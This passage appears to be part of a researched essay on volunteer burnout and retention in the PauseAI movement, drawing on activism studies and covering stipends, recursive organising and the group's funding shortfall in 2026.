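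Whether this was good advice depends on whether he was right about the time available. Someone who campaigns 60 hours a week and burns out after four weeks contributes 240 hours, while someone who campaigns five hours a week contributes 260 in a year and may carry on. The first person would be far more useful if governments were going to decide about a treaty within the month, but the second would be more useful if the decision takes years.

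A few days of overtime rarely harm anyone, but repeated emergency appeals could keep a volunteer who took each one literally working overtime for years. PauseAI had raised similar hopes of a surge a year earlier, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, and none seems to have followed.

Activists may also leave out of despair. A person who expects extinction within two years and sees no progress towards a treaty might reasonably prefer to spend that time with their family. Rest or a lighter workload wouldn't bring them back, because they would have left over a belief rather than exhaustion. No pause activist appears to have publicly given this reason, but it probably happens, since it follows easily from what some of them believe.

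### What burnout looks like in other movements

Burnout is lasting exhaustion and loss of belief in one's effectiveness that leads activists to withdraw. Someone who needs a week off after organising a march hasn't burnt out, nor has an organiser who leaves because they are moving to another city. Psychologists usually include a third element, cynicism towards the people one is meant to help or work with. Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson set out the best-known burnout questionnaire in *The Measurement of Experienced Burnout* (1981), which they developed with people in jobs such as teaching, nursing and social work.

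Paul Gorski, who studies activism and education, has interviewed American activists about burnout in several movements. For *Fighting Racism, Battling Burnout* (2019), he spoke to 30 racial justice activists who had burned out. He sorted the causes they described into four groups: their own emotional investment and sense of responsibility, the racism they lived with, backlash against their activism, and conflict with other activists.

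Gorski, Stacy Lopresti-Goodman and Dallas Rising then studied 17 animal rights activists in *"Nobody's Paying Me to Cry"* (2019). The activists described the strain of constantly thinking about suffering that most people ignore, a culture that expected self-sacrifice, and infighting. They are probably the closer comparison for pause activists, who also spend their time on a harm that their friends and colleagues may not take seriously and whose work also has no clear end.

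Both studies interviewed only people who had burnt out. If activists who never burn out quarrel just as often, quarrels aren't the cause, but the researchers couldn't have learned that from these interviews. They would have needed a comparison group, like the people who applied to Freedom Summer but stayed at home. Interviews with committed activists also reveal little about volunteers who come to two meetings and then stop.

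Intense activism doesn't always end in burnout. About twenty years after Freedom Summer, Doug McAdam surveyed 212 people who had gone to Mississippi and 118 who had applied but withdrawn. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), he found that those who went were still more politically active. They also had lower incomes and were less likely to be married. Some of the difference in activism may predate that summer, since those who went already had more activist experience.

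There is direct evidence that AI activists have left because they moved, got busy or fell out with their group. Discouragement and fear are well documented, but the people who described them mostly stayed. Overwork and burnout are both likely, given the appeals for overwork and the number of people working full-time without pay, though nobody has measured burnout.

### Welcome calls and small tasks

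PauseAI first tries to keep people by offering each newcomer a one-to-one call. It also advertises a role hosting group welcome calls every two weeks. One stated purpose of its digital teams is to retain volunteers.

Some experimental evidence suggests that personal contact makes supporters more active. In *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), the political scientist Hahrie Han reports three field experiments with an American health organisation. Supporters were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the organisation approached them in a way that built a relationship. The experiments measured what supporters did soon afterwards, so they don't show that such contact keeps people active for a year.

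PauseAI's regular roles are limited to a few hours a week, which should keep people from taking on too much. They also end after three months, so people can stop without feeling they have let anyone down. PauseAI UK has built an online platform where volunteers choose clearly defined tasks that suit their skills and free time. Da Rui and Fournes are considering it for the other chapters.

Fixed terms might also encourage people to leave who would otherwise have stayed out of habit. PauseAI could check this, because every role comes up for renewal after three months. The share of volunteers who take on a second term would be a retention rate, and the group could calculate it from just a list of names and dates.

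### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI tries to reduce its dependence on a few people mainly by having each organiser train others. Da Rui and Fournes call this "recursive organising" and trace it to Ella Baker, who helped build the American civil rights movement. They also cite Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), which has much better evidence than most advice on the subject.

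Han compared local chapters of two American associations, one for doctors and one for environmentalists. She paired chapters that kept many people active with otherwise similar ones that didn't. Some of the less active chapters depended on what she calls lone wolves, who did most of the work themselves. The most active chapters both mobilised large numbers of people for quick actions and organised members by giving them responsibility, teaching them to use it and helping them form relationships with each other.

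PauseAI does some mobilising and some organising. Activoice is a mobilising tool, since it takes less than a minute to use and teaches the sender very little. PauseAI Australia now helps people write to politicians, which is closer to organising. The volunteer who once spent six hours on an email was working as a lone wolf.

The study supports PauseAI's plan but doesn't prove it will work. A chapter with plenty of keen members can spare people to train newcomers, so high activity may lead to good organising as well as result from it. The associations Han studied were also well established, while an organiser in a new PauseAI chapter may have nobody to train.

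Recursive organising also needs good retention in order to work at all. Suppose each organiser who stays long enough trains two replacements and then leaves. If all the trainees do the same, the number of organisers doubles with each generation:

2 × 1 = 2 new organisers for each old one

If half of them quit before they have trained anyone, each organiser is replaced by only one:

2 × 0.5 = 1

The group would then work hard at training and never grow. If more than half quit early, it would shrink.

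### Meeting in person

PauseAI lists community among its values and writes that activism is also about "making friends and feeling at home with a group". It encourages social gatherings as well as protests. PauseAI UK believes its social events keep people active, though it has no figures to show it.

Conferences seem to leave people keen to do more. PauseAI UK says the German chapter went home from the London conference of June 2025 with "renewed purpose" and organised a petition that 150 professors signed. Within weeks of the Brussels conference in February 2026, participants founded PauseAI Belgium and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence.

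People who travel to another country for a weekend of training are already unusually committed, and some would surely have started something anyway. Enthusiasm in the first few weeks is also weak evidence about whether people will stay active for years. About 60 volunteers went to the London conference, so someone could find out in an afternoon how many were still active 18 months later.

Da Rui and Fournes admit that PauseAI's first team retreat produced no clear results, and say they now plan events around a more definite purpose.

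### Stipends

By January 2026, PauseAI had received 46 donations totalling €10,608 towards its volunteer stipends of €175 a month. Its target was €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers for a year. Other donors had promised to match what people gave. The appeal had reached its target if the total didn't yet include the matching money, but had only enough for five volunteers if it did.

PauseAI seems optimistic in describing its €175 monthly stipend as "the difference between sending a few emails and leading a chapter". At €14 an hour, the stipend replaces about 12 hours of paid work a month, or three hours a week. That is enough for a student to give up a short café shift, but not for someone with rent to pay to give up a job. The money goes further where living costs are low, and it may matter most to people already volunteering full-time on their savings.

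Small payments can also backfire. Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette's *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?* (1999) found that among Swiss volunteers, larger payments went with more hours, but receiving any payment at all went with fewer, perhaps because people began to see their volunteering as a badly paid job. The data came from a survey, so paid volunteers may have differed from unpaid ones in other ways. A PauseAI organiser who already works 40 hours a week unpaid is unlikely to do less because someone pays for her groceries.

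### The October 2026 deadline

Paid staff solve some of these problems, because they can welcome newcomers on a weekday and keep a chapter going when its leader moves away. The Future of Life Institute's grant let PauseAI advertise four paid posts. But volunteers who rely on paid staff lose that support if the money runs out, and in mid-2026 PauseAI expected its money to last only until October. PauseAI UK's funding ran only to the end of June.

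A possible reason for the shortage came up in the discussion of PauseAI's break with PauseAI US. One commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, had refused all grants for advocacy and had told PauseAI so. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI too anxious about offending funders.

Ondřej Kubů, a reader of da Rui and Fournes's post, asked what existing volunteers had been told. Those putting a lot of time into organising would presumably want to know whether the central team would still exist in six months. Kubů also asked what would happen to their projects if it didn't.

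Fournes replied that the post itself was a way of being open with volunteers as well as donors. He didn't want to worry people more than the situation warranted and "demotivate them unnecessarily". Volunteers who expect a group to close may leave early and hasten its closure, but those who learn the truth late may never trust its leaders again. Fournes was confident of finding the money, and had just heard of a donation that should cover two more months. If all else failed, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

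Losing the central funding would have hurt some chapters more than others. Someone from PauseAI Australia said its volunteers didn't depend on the money and would carry on, although they would miss the support. PauseAI France already funded itself. A new chapter with two organisers and no money would have suffered much more.

Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK in September, weeks before the original deadline. PauseAI had more newcomers to look after than ever before, at a time when it was least certain who would be paid to do it.

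The movement was still active after October. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* advertised a march for 14 November with PauseAI's French chapter and Stop the AI Race. The planned route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro. A week later, PauseAI's London rally drew up to 1,000 people, according to Mills.

Neither event shows whether the central team still had its funding. The French chapter could organise a march without it, and PauseAI UK has its own budget. The extra donation should also have funded the central team into December, even without more money. It is unclear whether PauseAI has since found a longer-term grant or begun to rely on volunteers. On 25 November, Gates still described grassroots groups in general as very underfunded and wrote that they could use more money within "weeks, not months".
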